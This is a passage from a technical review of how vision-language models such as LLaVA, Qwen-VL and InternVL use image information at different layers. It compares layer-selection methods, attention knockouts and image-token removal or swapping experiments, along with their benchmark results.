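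Now suppose that at layer 2 the sky takes 0.80 in both runs, while the question adds 0.03 to the sign and 0.04 to the car. The VAQ there is only 0.05. A map of raw attention would highlight the sky at both layers. Real models have this problem too. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that the most attended patch in Qwen3-VL-8B almost never lay on the object the question was about until they removed the sinks. Removing them left nearly all of the model's answers unchanged.

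Because the differences are squared, the VAQ is higher when the same total increase in attention is concentrated on fewer patches. If a question adds 0.16 to the attention on a single patch, the VAQ is 0.16. If it adds 0.04 to each of four patches, the total increase is the same but the VAQ is 0.08. So a question about the whole scene can have a lower VAQ than a question about one object, even if both shift the same amount of attention.

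To get a score for the whole layer, LASER averages the heads with the highest scores:

$$\text{VAQ}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} \text{VAQ}_{\ell,h}$$

With $K = 2$, a layer whose three heads score 0.13, 0.07 and 0.01 scores 0.10. LASER chooses the layer with the highest score, averages the difference maps of that layer's top heads, and crops the image around the region that stands out. The crop is half the width and height of the original, but at least 224 by 224 pixels, because CLIP's features get worse on very small inputs.

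LASER has one more step for harder cases. It masks the patches that gained the most attention from the question, and runs the model on the crop with and without the mask. If $z^{+}$ is the score of a candidate word with the patches visible and $z^{-}$ its score with them masked, the final score is

$$s = z^{+} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the experiments. Suppose "yes" scores 5 when the sign is visible and 2 when it is masked, while "no" scores 6 in both cases. The final scores are 8 for "yes" and 6 for "no", so the model now gives the answer that depends on the sign. Zhu and colleagues adapted this decoding step from earlier work that compared an image with a noisy copy of itself.

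### Results on POPE, TextVQA and A-OKVQA

Zhu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on three benchmarks that they consider increasingly complex. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, average VAQ spiked sharply at layer 14, and LASER chose that layer for the great majority of questions. On A-OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge and reasoning, activity was broader and VAQ was generally higher in later layers. Results on TextVQA fell in between, with LASER still choosing layer 14 most often but choosing later layers for a considerable share of the questions.

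They then removed parts of LASER to see how much each contributed to accuracy on TextVQA.

| TextVQA accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Original image only | 42.82 | 60.42 |
| Crop from fixed layer 14 | 47.28 | 62.54 |
| Crop from the layer with the highest VAQ | 49.34 | 64.28 |
| Same crop, with the decoding step | 53.92 | 65.36 |

Choosing the layer added 2.06 points for LLaVA-1.5, less than a fifth of the total gain of 11.1 points. Cropping from a fixed layer and adding the decoding step each added more than twice as much. For Qwen-VL, choosing the layer added 1.74 points and the decoding step added 1.08. The decoding step masks patches using the map from the chosen layer, so part of its effect may come from choosing the layer well. A test of the decoding step with layer 14 fixed would have shown whether it does.

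The improvement from choosing the layer is also small enough that chance could have affected it. TextVQA's validation set has 5,000 questions, so 2.06 points would be about 100 questions. Zhu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which makes the model's output vary from run to run, and they give no error bars for these scores.

A-OKVQA matters more than TextVQA for the argument about complexity, but the breakdown covers only TextVQA. The full LASER method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on A-OKVQA from 23.63% to 28.18%, compared with 23.95% for ViCrop. The earlier decoding method with the noisy image, which uses no cropping or layer selection, reached 25.54%. Much of LASER's advantage on A-OKVQA could therefore come from its decoding step.

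The baselines are also puzzling. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues report 59.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on A-OKVQA without cropping. Both groups used short free-form answers, so they must have prompted the model or scored its answers differently. On TextVQA, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues report 55.2% with a fixed layer, higher than LASER's 53.9%, but they started from a higher baseline and always took the most likely word instead of sampling. Their version of ViCrop also kept the original image beside the crop, while LASER uses only the crop.

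### Other explanations for the pattern

POPE and A-OKVQA differ in more than complexity. POPE's questions all follow one template, changing only the object's name, so the best layer probably varies little between them. A-OKVQA mixes questions about where things are, what they are for and why something is happening. If each kind had a sharp peak at a different layer, the average would still look broad. The model also prepares the last token for a different sort of output when the answer is yes or no, as in POPE, than when it could be any word.

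Image size is a less likely explanation for the difference between POPE and A-OKVQA. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues report average image sizes of 584 by 478 pixels for POPE, 581 by 480 for A-OKVQA and 954 by 818 for TextVQA. LLaVA-1.5 has to shrink TextVQA's larger images more, which could affect how easily its attention focuses on the right patch.

The results on locating objects fit the theory poorly. Zhu and colleagues used RefCOCO, in which a phrase describes an object in a photograph, and measured how much of the attention fell inside the object's box. LASER chose the fixed layer, layer 14, for only 32.55% of the examples. If locating an object were a simple task for the middle layers, we would expect a pattern like POPE's. Some of the phrases may require a search through several similar objects, which would make the task harder. But we can't tell from the percentage whether the other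 choices were deeper or shallower, and even layer 13 or 15 would count as a different choice.

LASER's maps put more attention on the right object than ViCrop's. On RefCOCO+, a version of the test with different phrases, 38.4% of LLaVA-1.5's attention fell inside the box with LASER's map, compared with 27.3% with ViCrop's. The two maps differ in layer, heads and how they compare prompts, so the layer may account for only part of the improvement.

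Using an image at a deeper layer is also different from using it again. Evidence of reuse would require VAQ to rise, fall and rise again across layers for the same question. An average over many questions can't show this, because one group of questions may peak early and another late. In the paper's illustrated example, a complex question first draws attention to a conspicuous but irrelevant part of the image, and attention reaches the right part at a deeper layer. This could be a single, slower search rather than a return to the image.

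VAQ measures only attention, so it doesn't show that the chosen layer matters to the answer. The accuracy gains don't establish this either, because LASER feeds the crop to the model as a new image, which the model processes from the first layer onward. A better answer is evidence that the map pointed to a useful region, but much weaker evidence that the original run extracted information from that region at the chosen layer. The masking in the decoding step has the same limitation, since it hides the patches from every layer at once.

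### Two questions about the same image

The paired GQA questions of Sun and colleagues avoid some of these problems, because each pair shares an image and all the questions come from one benchmark. For each question, Sun and colleagues standardized the attention scores over the image tokens and averaged them inside the box around the object. The layer with the highest average located the object best.

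Layer 14 was again the best fixed choice, but it had the highest score for only 22.8% of the questions and was among the top five layers for 52.7%. On average, it was 4.6 layers away from the best one.

Some of this variation could be noise, since several neighbouring layers may score almost the same. But the best layer can often be predicted without access to the box, which suggests that at least part of the variation is real. Sun and colleagues compared the attention under the real question with the attention under "What is shown in this image?" and took the layer where the two distributions differed most. This was the best layer for 47.8% of the questions and one of the top five for 79.8%. The method resembles VAQ, but it averages over all heads and all question tokens, while VAQ uses selected heads and the last token.

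The differences were modest. The 128 most attended tokens at layer 14 covered 61.3% of the target region on average. Choosing the layer by comparing questions raised this to 64.1%, and using the best layer for every question raised it to 66.2%. Sun and colleagues also used the chosen layer's attention to decide which 11.1% of the image tokens to keep. Both models they tested this way retained more of their performance than with any fixed layer, but only by 0.75 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.99 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

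Sun and colleagues didn't sort their questions by difficulty, so their results are good evidence that the relevant layer changes with the question, but not that it moves deeper as questions get harder. The results also mean that comparisons between benchmarks need stronger evidence. If the best layer varies this much among questions that are each about a single object, a later peak on one A-OKVQA question may have nothing to do with reasoning.

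### How well one deep layer can do

Another way to examine the need for a flexible layer is to see how much a fixed one loses. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) used separate vision models to mark an image region likely to matter. At a single layer, it then added 5 to the pre-softmax attention scores of image tokens inside the region and subtracted 2 from those outside it. This multiplies the weight of an inside token relative to an outside one by $e^{7}$, or about 1,100.

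Song and Yoo chose the layer for LLaVA-1.5-7B before running any benchmark. One of their two criteria was how much the most attended 5% of image tokens overlapped across different prompts about the same image. Both criteria favoured layer 24 of 32, counting from zero. Steering attention there raised the TextVQA score from 44.0% to 54.6%, while the best layer for that benchmark gave 55.4%. On GQA, the score rose from 57.1% to 62.3%, compared with 62.8% for the best layer. When they replaced the marked region with a random set of tokens, the gains disappeared.

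One fixed layer thus captured more than 90% of the possible gain on both benchmarks. That layer is ten layers deeper than the one ViCrop uses in the same model and the one where VAQ spikes on POPE. Song and Yoo measured how much the set of most attended tokens changes between prompts, while VAQ measures how much weight the question adds in a few heads. The layer where attention depends most on the question evidently can vary with how one measures dependence.

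Steering at layer 24 raised accuracy by 10.6 points on TextVQA but only 0.4 on POPE. This is weak evidence that simple and complex tasks rely on different layers, because steering helped little on POPE at any depth, with a gain of just 0.9 points at the best layer. Song and Yoo also steered LLaVA-1.5 at two layers at once. On TextVQA, pairs of very early layers averaged 19.2%, pairs of middle layers 62.0% and pairs of late layers 62.4%, so reading text benefited about as much from the middle layers as from the late ones. Because steering forces attention onto a region, it shows what a layer can contribute, which may differ from what the layer contributes without steering.

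### Key layers for different kinds of task

*RATION* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) assigns key layers to each kind of task (recognition, counting, spatial reasoning and reading text) instead of choosing a layer for each question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, whose 36 layers are numbered from zero, the key layers are 16 and 18 for counting and 23 and 24 for reading. RATION predicts the kind of task from how strongly each layer changes the tokens' internal states. It then adjusts attention to the image at the matching key layers, spreading it more widely for counting and concentrating it for the other tasks.

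RATION guessed the kind of task correctly for between 86% and 90% of Qwen3-VL-8B's test examples, depending on the task. But each kind of task came from its own dataset, and the datasets use very different prompts. The spatial questions from OmniSpatial come with a long set of instructions, while those from MME come with an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase. If the test kept these prompts, RATION's guesses may have been partly based on the prompt format.

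RATION improved Qwen3-VL-8B's results on seven benchmarks by an average of 1.4%. On ChartQA, which asks questions about charts, the score rose from 74.1 to 75.1. When Xu and colleagues applied the adjustment to every layer, the score fell to 70.2, which they take as evidence that the key layers matter. But changing 36 layers disturbs the model far more than changing two. A fairer comparison would apply the same kind of adjustment to the counting layers during a reading task and to the reading layers during a counting task.

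Their stronger evidence comes from the experiment they used to find the key layers. They disabled the image tokens' keys and values from a chosen layer onward and recorded the score on one benchmark for each kind of task. The layer at which a score recovers roughly marks the information horizon for that task. The table shows some results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with layers counted from one.

| Image disabled from layer (of 36) | POPE (recognition) | MME counting | ChartQA (reading) | OmniSpatial (spatial) |
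|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67.0 | 98.3 | 19.5 | 31.4 |
| 18 | 81.5 | 108.3 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| 21 | 85.0 | 173.3 | 26.5 | 29.6 |
| 24 | 85.5 | 173.3 | 26.0 | 32.4 |
| 26 | 86.0 | 173.3 | 69.5 | 31.8 |
| 36 | 86.5 | 173.3 | 73.7 | 38.1 |

The recognition score had mostly recovered by layer 18, the counting score by layer 21, and the chart-reading score only around layer 26. The late recovery for charts also appears in two other models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the ChartQA score was 23.5 when the image was missing from layer 23 onward and 70.0 when it was missing from layer 24 onward. In InternVL3.5-8B, which has 36 layers, the score rose from 24 to 57 when the starting layer moved from 24 to 25. These results are better evidence of a shift to deeper layers than the VAQ profiles, because Xu and colleagues changed the model's access to the image and measured the effect on its answers.

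The method did not work equally well on every model. With the image removed from layer 29 of 32 onward, LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored 84 on POPE. It scored 0 with the image removed from layer 30 onward, and 82 with it removed from layer 31 onward. Removing the image from layer 29 onward also removes it from layer 30, so the score of 0 can't mean that the model needed the image at layer 30. The intervention may have disrupted the model. Xu and colleagues describe it as setting the keys to zero, and the softmax still gives a zero key a positive weight, which takes attention away from the text.

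Of the four tasks, the spatial one is closest to the reasoning that Zhu and colleagues had in mind. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.0 on OmniSpatial with the image disabled from the first layer and 38.1 with it disabled only at the last. In between, the score mostly stayed near 30, except for an unexplained jump to about 53 at layers 29 and 30. Because the model did almost as well without the image, these results can't show which layers use it for spatial reasoning. The evidence in *RATION* for a shift to deeper layers therefore comes mainly from chart reading, which combines fine detail with inference.

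## Blocking attention between image and text at chosen layers

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to certain other tokens at chosen layers and leaves every other connection open. It is more selective than the method Xu and colleagues used to look for key layers, which disabled the image for every token at once. For example, an experimenter can stop the question tokens from attending to the image at layers 6 to 14 while still letting the last token attend to it. If the answer gets worse, the model probably used information that passed through the blocked connections. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues took the method from a 2023 study in which Geva and colleagues traced how text-only language models recall facts.

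### How a knockout works

The causal mask already sets some attention weights to zero, and a knockout adds more entries to it. Let $S$ be the tokens to hide and $T$ the tokens that may no longer read them. In the chosen layers, the mask for token $i$ reading token $j$ becomes

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

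The blocked weights become zero in every head, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. Suppose a question token gives 0.30 of its attention to the image and 0.35 to the start-of-input marker. With the image hidden, the marker's weight rises to 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50. A knockout therefore also changes how much the token draws from every position it can still attend to, and this change may cause some of the damage.

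Blocking a single layer has a smaller effect, probably because neighbouring layers can supply the same information. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked a window of nine layers and moved the window through the model. Their result for layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14. They measured the damage as the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

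Here $p_1$ is the probability before the knockout and $p_2$ is the probability after it. If the probability of "wood" falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the change is (0.32 − 0.80) / 0.80, or −60%. The model might now answer "metal", or "wood" might still be the most likely word. A fall of 21% would leave "wood" at 0.63 and the answer unchanged, so measuring probability can detect effects that accuracy misses.

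Other studies block a connection from a chosen layer onward instead of within a moving window. This shows the layer after which the model no longer needs the connection, much like the information horizon, whereas a window tests whether the model can do without the connection in one stretch of layers.

A knockout with no effect is harder to interpret. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes an experiment that blocked attention from the answer position to the question. Accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because punctuation and other tokens after the question had already attended to it and could pass its content on. The knockout measured what direct attention to the question added, not the model's total access to the question. The same applies to blocking attention from the last token to an image.

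### The same layers for six kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models on 5,525 questions of six types from GQA. LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B have 32 layers, and LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40. Their main results are for the 13B model.

They first blocked the last token from attending to the question. This lowered the answer's probability for all six question types, by up to about 30% for questions about an object's attributes, and the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Blocking the last token from attending to the image had almost no effect, except slightly on questions about an object's position. So in this model, visual information seems to reach the last token mainly through the question tokens.

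They then blocked the question tokens from attending to the image. The probability fell by about 60% on average with the window at layers 0 to 4, and there was a second, smaller drop near layer 10.

| Type of question | Example | Number | Drop near layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" | 1,000 | larger |
| Choose a category | "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" | 1,000 | larger |
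| Choose a relation | "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" | 964 | larger |
| Find an attribute | "In which part of the image is the dog?" | 1,000 | larger |
| Compare attributes | "What is common to the bike and the dog?" | 570 | smaller |
| Logic about objects | "Are there either women or men that are running?" | 991 | smaller |

The four larger drops averaged about 21%. Both drops occurred at the same layers for all six types, and only their size varied.

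The window at layer 10 begins at layer 6, so it does not block attention in the first few layers. The second drop therefore shows that the question tokens receive information from the image that they had not received in those early layers. Zhu and colleagues associate this second use of the image with complex questions, but here it also occurs for a question as simple as whether a door is wood or metal.

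The two drops depend on different parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues hid the patches containing the objects in the question separately from the other patches. Hiding the other patches caused most of the first drop, and hiding the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first take in the general scene and then the relevant objects. The result was the same when they left out patches with unusually large feature vectors, about three per image, which may hold information about the whole scene.

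The type of question affected which words received the visual information. With "wood or metal", the second transfer went to the correct option far more than to the wrong one, and information from the options reached the last token at higher layers. With "to the right or to the left of the bed", where the options come in the middle of the sentence, most of the visual information went to other words.

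### How far this counts against a shift

The drop came no later for comparison and logic questions than for attribute questions. It should have come later if the model used the image at deeper layers for harder questions, so this result is the main causal evidence against a shift.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same sequence on A-OKVQA, where Zhu and colleagues found that VAQ was higher in later layers. The two results are compatible because VAQ tracks only the last token, and blocking that token's attention to the image had little effect in the knockouts. Its attention in deep layers may change when a question is hard without affecting the answer much.

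However, the "hard" questions were ones that the models found easy. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 53% on GQA's open questions about relations, so Zhang and colleagues left that group out. It scored 71% on comparison questions overall, and they kept only a subtype on which it did better, which asks what two objects have in common. Such questions have only a few plausible answers, such as "color" or "material", so a model may be able to guess from the words alone. That could also explain why hiding the image near layer 10 did less damage on these questions.

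None of the six types requires reading text or searching for a small detail, so they don't test for the late recovery that Xu and colleagues found with charts in three newer models. The answers were also single words or short phrases, so the results don't cover any use of the image while a model writes a longer response.

The nine-layer window covers almost a quarter of the 13B model's layers, so it could easily hide a shift of two or three layers. When Zhang and colleagues widened the window to up to 15 layers on the attribute questions, the two drops gradually merged. The results are good evidence against a large shift, such as from layer 10 to layer 25, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

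The results differed across the four models, although all belong to one family and use the same image encoder. The first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B model, and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B showed only one visible drop. The two stages reappeared in that model when Zhang and colleagues blocked the object patches and the other patches separately.

### Naming an object

The results differ for the simplest task, naming an object. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions such as "What is on the bench?" about 100 hand-picked images. The researchers supplied the start of the answer, "It is a", so that the next word would name the object. They then blocked attention from the last token to parts of the image, about ten layers at a time. The table gives the share of performance that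 remained, where 1.00 means that blocking had no effect. The object region includes the patches immediately around the object.

| Layers blocked (of 32) | Object hidden from the last token | Rest of the image hidden from the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Blocking attention to the object reduced performance most at layers 15 to 24, while blocking attention to the rest of the image reduced it only in the first ten layers. Neo and colleagues conclude that the last token receives contextual information first and information directly from the object in later layers. They found a similar pattern for the object in a second model, LLaVA-Phi-3. However, the test had only 100 questions, so the difference between scores of 0.82 and 0.89 is at most seven answers.

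They also tested Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the model might collect a summary of the image in the bottom row of image tokens. Blocking that row from attending to the other image tokens had no effect at any depth.

Compared with the GQA results, these results show the opposite order to the one the complexity hypothesis predicts. In the 7B model, the last token's attention to the object is most useful about halfway to three-quarters of the way through the layers. In the 13B model, information about the relevant objects reaches the question tokens about a quarter of the way through for attribute and comparison questions. The models and methods differ, so this doesn't show that simple questions use deeper layers. The gap may just reflect the difference between the route from the image to the last token and the route from the image to the question tokens.

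### Describing a whole photograph

Kaduri and colleagues studied longer answers by asking InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs, first normally and then with parts of the attention blocked. GPT-4 listed the objects in the original and new descriptions and matched the two lists. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original) and recall (the share of objects in the original that were also in the new one). If the original named eight objects and the new description named four, three of them the same, precision would be 0.75, recall 0.375 and F1 0.50. Human raters agreed with GPT-4's decisions about objects 95.7% of the time. However, F1 was only about 0.8 even when blocking changed little, because the matching was inconsistent.

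When Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from the generated tokens to the image tokens at every layer, F1 was 0.4. The model still described a black cat in a white sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste. The tokens of the instruction, "describe the image", had evidently encoded the gist of the photograph. When the researchers instead blocked attention from the instruction to the image, F1 fell to zero, although the generated tokens could still attend to every image token.

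That zero may overstate how much information was lost. In the examples Kaduri and colleagues show, the model's outputs were apologies stating that it couldn't describe or access images. The knockout may have removed the signal that an image was present, triggering a refusal before the model could use the direct route. Supplying the first few words of the description, as Neo and colleagues did with "It is a", might have raised the score.

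Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention to the image from a chosen layer onward. Scores rose sharply as they moved the cutoff from layer 20 to layer 40 of 80, and blocking after layer 40 made hardly any difference. When they allowed access to the image only at layers 20 to 40, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, even with both the instruction and the generated words blocked from the image outside that range. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 4 to 20 of 32 carried most of the information.

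InternVL2-76B used fine details from the image in the same middle layers as the gist. The researchers examined 231 objects that the model omitted when its generated words were blocked from attending to the image. In the original, unblocked run, when the model wrote the words for these objects, its middle-layer attention peaked on the object or within one token of it almost 73% of the time. This is only attention evidence, but it fits the blocking experiments, where restoring direct access to the image at layers 20 to 40 brought back most of the missing objects. In this model, a more detailed description seems to depend more on direct access to the image than on deeper layers.

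The results for the early layers are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found their largest drop, 60%, at layers 0 to 4 of LLaVA-1.5-13B, yet InternVL2-76B described photographs almost normally with no access to the image before layer 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early drop was small, and Choraria and colleagues found that skipping the first four layers lowered the POPE score by less than two points. The 60% drop may therefore be partly peculiar to the 13B model. The smaller drop near layer 10 fits better with results from other models.

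### Why the three studies disagree about the route

Zhang and colleagues found that the direct route from the image to the last token hardly mattered. Neo and colleagues found that the last token gets information about the object directly from the image, and Kaduri and colleagues found that details come directly from the image while the gist comes through the instruction tokens. These findings conflict partly because the studies blocked different connections. Neo and colleagues never blocked attention from the question tokens to the image, so their results can't show that the direct route is the main one.

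Their results suggest that other routes are important too. When they replaced the object's tokens and those around it with an average token, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 87% of its correct answers. When they instead hid the same tokens only from the last token, at every layer, it lost 33%. Most of the information must have reached the last token through other tokens, either words in the question or neighbouring parts of the image.

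The task probably matters too. A question such as "wood or metal?" already contains the answer, so visual information can be added to the word "wood" before the last token attends to it. But "What is on the bench?" contains no word for the object. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that naming the main object in a photograph hardly involves the words of the question.

Salazar and colleagues' knockouts on Qwen3-VL-4B support the same conclusion. Hiding the image from the text tokens cut accuracy by about 41 points on two sets of spatial questions but did not lower it on recognizing coloured shapes. Hiding the image from the last token usually had little effect on either kind of task, possibly because the model switched to the route through the text tokens.

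Image information also passes through the text tokens when models judge whether a request is safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) measured how much changing the image changed the verdict. At least 92% of that effect remained when the last token could not attend to the image, but only 24% to 56% remained when the text after the image could not attend to it.

### Knockouts outside the LLaVA family

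Blocking attention usually makes a model perform worse, so it is hard to tell whether the model lost information it needed or was disrupted more generally. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, avoided this problem by blocking distracting information. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question about one image together with five irrelevant images. Blocking the text's attention to the irrelevant images at layers 9 to 17 of 28 corrected 47% of the errors those images had caused and made only 5% of the correct answers wrong.

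Blocking attention between the images at the same layers corrected 10% of the errors but made 57% of the correct answers wrong. The harmful information therefore seems to have entered through the text tokens in the middle layers. This is strong evidence that visual information passes through the text tokens in a model outside the LLaVA family, although the experiment is unusual in that most of the images are distractions.

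The depth at which a model uses the image also varies between model families. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, hid an object's image tokens from all tokens after the image, four layers at a time. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B either to list the objects in a photograph or to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. The LLaVA models did worst when the tokens were hidden in early to middle layers, and InternVL3.5-8B did worst when they were hidden in middle to later layers. A result about the middle layers of LLaVA may therefore not hold for InternVL, even on the same task.

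Schaumlöffel and colleagues' comparison of listing objects with locating them gives some support to a shift. The two tasks shared early layers in every model, but locating an object also depended on later layers. They conclude that the models first identify an object and then work out its boundaries. The extra layers might reflect a need for precision more than a further step of reasoning, because a bounding box must be fairly precise to count as correct, whereas a list only has to include the object's name. The difference in depth wasn't large. When the researchers tested individual attention heads by another method, most of those that mattered for either task were at layers 11 to 16 in the LLaVA models and 16 to 22 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B.

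*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. They hid the image from the question tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from a chosen layer onward, and had the model answer without writing out its reasoning. One task was to count the shapes of a given colour in an artificial scene of six or seven objects. The other was to answer simple TallyQA questions about how many of something appear in a photograph.

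The knockout lowered accuracy on the artificial scenes when it began below about layer 44 of 64, but on the photographs only when it began below about layer 24. Blocking the answer's attention to the image did not lower accuracy on either counting task. The question tokens thus seem to depend on the image for about 20 more layers on the artificial scenes than on the photographs. The extra step of picking out one colour might explain the difference.

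The set-up might also explain it. In the TallyQA test, the image came in an earlier turn of the conversation, together with a first question and a reply. Osaka and colleagues let that text attend to the image normally and kept its stored states, so the later question could get visual information from the text even after losing access to the image. The artificial scenes had no earlier turn, so the question had no such substitute. Adding an earlier turn to the artificial task might move the cutoff well below layer 44, even if the question were no easier or harder.

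## Removing or swapping image tokens at chosen layers

When researchers block one route from the image to the answer, the model can often use the other. Deleting the image tokens from layer k onward blocks both, because no later layer can read the image. FastV deleted half of the image tokens after layer 2, but most of the experiments below delete all of them and vary the layer. These experiments locate the information horizon, the point where the model stops needing the image. It may be well past the layer where the image matters most.

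### The information horizon

Wu and colleagues explain the horizon with a score for how much one image token contributes at a given layer. They run the model normally up to layer $i$, delete every image token except token $k$, and record the probability $p_k$ of the correct first token of the answer. Then they delete token $k$ as well and record the new probability, $p_{\text{text}}$. The difference is the token's information:

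$$I_i(V_k) = p_k - p_{\text{text}}$$

If the correct answer "no" has a probability of 0.55 with no image tokens after layer 10, and 0.62 when only one patch of the parking sign is kept, that patch scores 0.07. Wu and colleagues keep one token and delete the rest because neighbouring patches often hold the same information, so deleting a single token usually changes very little.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores differ widely between patches at layers 1 to 7. In a photograph of a baseball game, for example, they are high around the player and low on the grass. The differences start to shrink at layer 9, and by layer 16 of 32 the scores are close to zero everywhere. Deleting all the image tokens at layer 16 changes the model's MME score only slightly.

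To check the score, Wu and colleagues deleted the 75% of tokens with the least information at layer 10. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. They conclude that these tokens interfere with the model. However, the score is calculated using the correct answer, so it favours tokens that push the model towards that answer. Performance could therefore improve even if the deleted tokens did no harm.

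The table gives the horizons they found by deleting all the image tokens.

| Model | ScienceQA, MME, POPE | TextVQA, OCRBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | about layer 15 | about layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | about layer 20 | about layer 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (36 layers) | about layer 20 | about layer 34 |

All three models need the image through more layers when they have to read text, and the two newer models need it almost to the last layer. Wu and colleagues argue that models with better vision use the image at deeper layers, but the three models also differ in their encoders, training and number of image tokens.

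In another experiment, they cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image tokens by about half before the first layer, then either deleted the rest at layer 26 of 28 or randomly thinned them at layer 25 to a quarter of the original number. The model scored 75.8% on TextVQA after deletion and 82.8% after random thinning. On ScienceQA, the scores were 70.0% and 70.3%. So reading text benefits from the image in the last three layers, although the model doesn't seem to need any particular patches there.

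### Swapping the image at a single layer

Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, run a model on one image but, at a single layer, replace the image tokens' stored keys and values with those from another image. The two images differ in one respect, such as the number of objects. If the answer changes, the model was using that layer's image tokens.

They did this at each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for four visual functions. Some layer numbers differ between parts of the paper, so the table gives both.

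| Function | How the two images differ | What counts as a change | Layer in the results (of 28) | Layer elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | One shows the object, the other is blank | The model answers that the object is absent | 0–10, with weaker effects at almost all layers | 18 |
| Counting | Different numbers of an object | The model gives another number | about 12 (87.4% changed) | 14–16 |
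| Locating an object | Same object in another place | The predicted box matches the new place | 18 (100%) | no other figure |
| Reading text | Different words on a blank background | The model writes something else | 22 (92.8%) | 22–24 |

The difference for recognition may not be an error, because layer 18 comes from an illustrated example and the results show some effect at almost every layer. The two figures for counting conflict, since a peak at layer 12 lies outside the range 14 to 16. But whichever figure is right, counting comes before locating an object, and reading text comes last.

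Shi and colleagues say that each function typically occupies only two or three layers. That seems too narrow for counting, because they later list 12 of the 28 layers (10 to 17 and 20 to 23) as those where a swap had any effect on counting.

The tests also differ in strictness. When the task is to locate an object, the model's box has to match the object's position in the second image. For counting and reading, any change in the answer is treated as a success, even if the swap merely confused the model. The paper also describes the swap as taking place during decoding, when the model generates its answer. If the question tokens had already absorbed information from the original image by then, the test would mainly measure the direct route.

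A large effect from a swap doesn't mean the model needs the image at that layer. Shi and colleagues found that removing the image tokens at one layer often changed the output too little to interpret. As in the knockout experiments, neighbouring layers can probably make up for the loss. A swap is more disruptive because it adds information that contradicts what those layers provide.

Their fine-tuning experiment gives some independent support for the counting layers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. Before training, the model scored 68.0% on the counting questions in CV-Bench, a test of visual and spatial skills. Training only the 12 counting layers raised the score to 72.6%, compared with 69.0% for training only the other layers and 70.9% for training all layers. The paper gives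 no error bars, so the gap between 72.6% and 70.9% could be due to chance.

### Reading text needs the image for longest

Ordinary benchmarks don't include pairs of nearly identical images, so for those benchmarks Shi and colleagues removed image tokens instead of swapping them. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing the image from the last eight layers leaves it available to the model only at layers 1 to 20.

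| Image removed from | ScienceQA | MMMU | POPE | CV-Bench | ChartQA | TextVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 87.2 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Last 4 (of 28) | 87.4 | 50.8 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Last 8 | 87.4 | 50.6 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 20.5 | 15.3 | 5.5 |
| Last 12 | 87.2 | 50.2 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 17.4 | 13.8 | 3.7 |

With the image removed from the last eight layers, the model can hardly read text, but it recognises objects and answers exam questions as well as before. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B shows the same pattern at a shallower depth. When the image was removed from the last 16 of its 32 layers, its POPE score fell from 86.4 to 86.0, while its TextVQA score fell from 47.2 to 18.1. These results fit the horizons Wu and colleagues found in both models.

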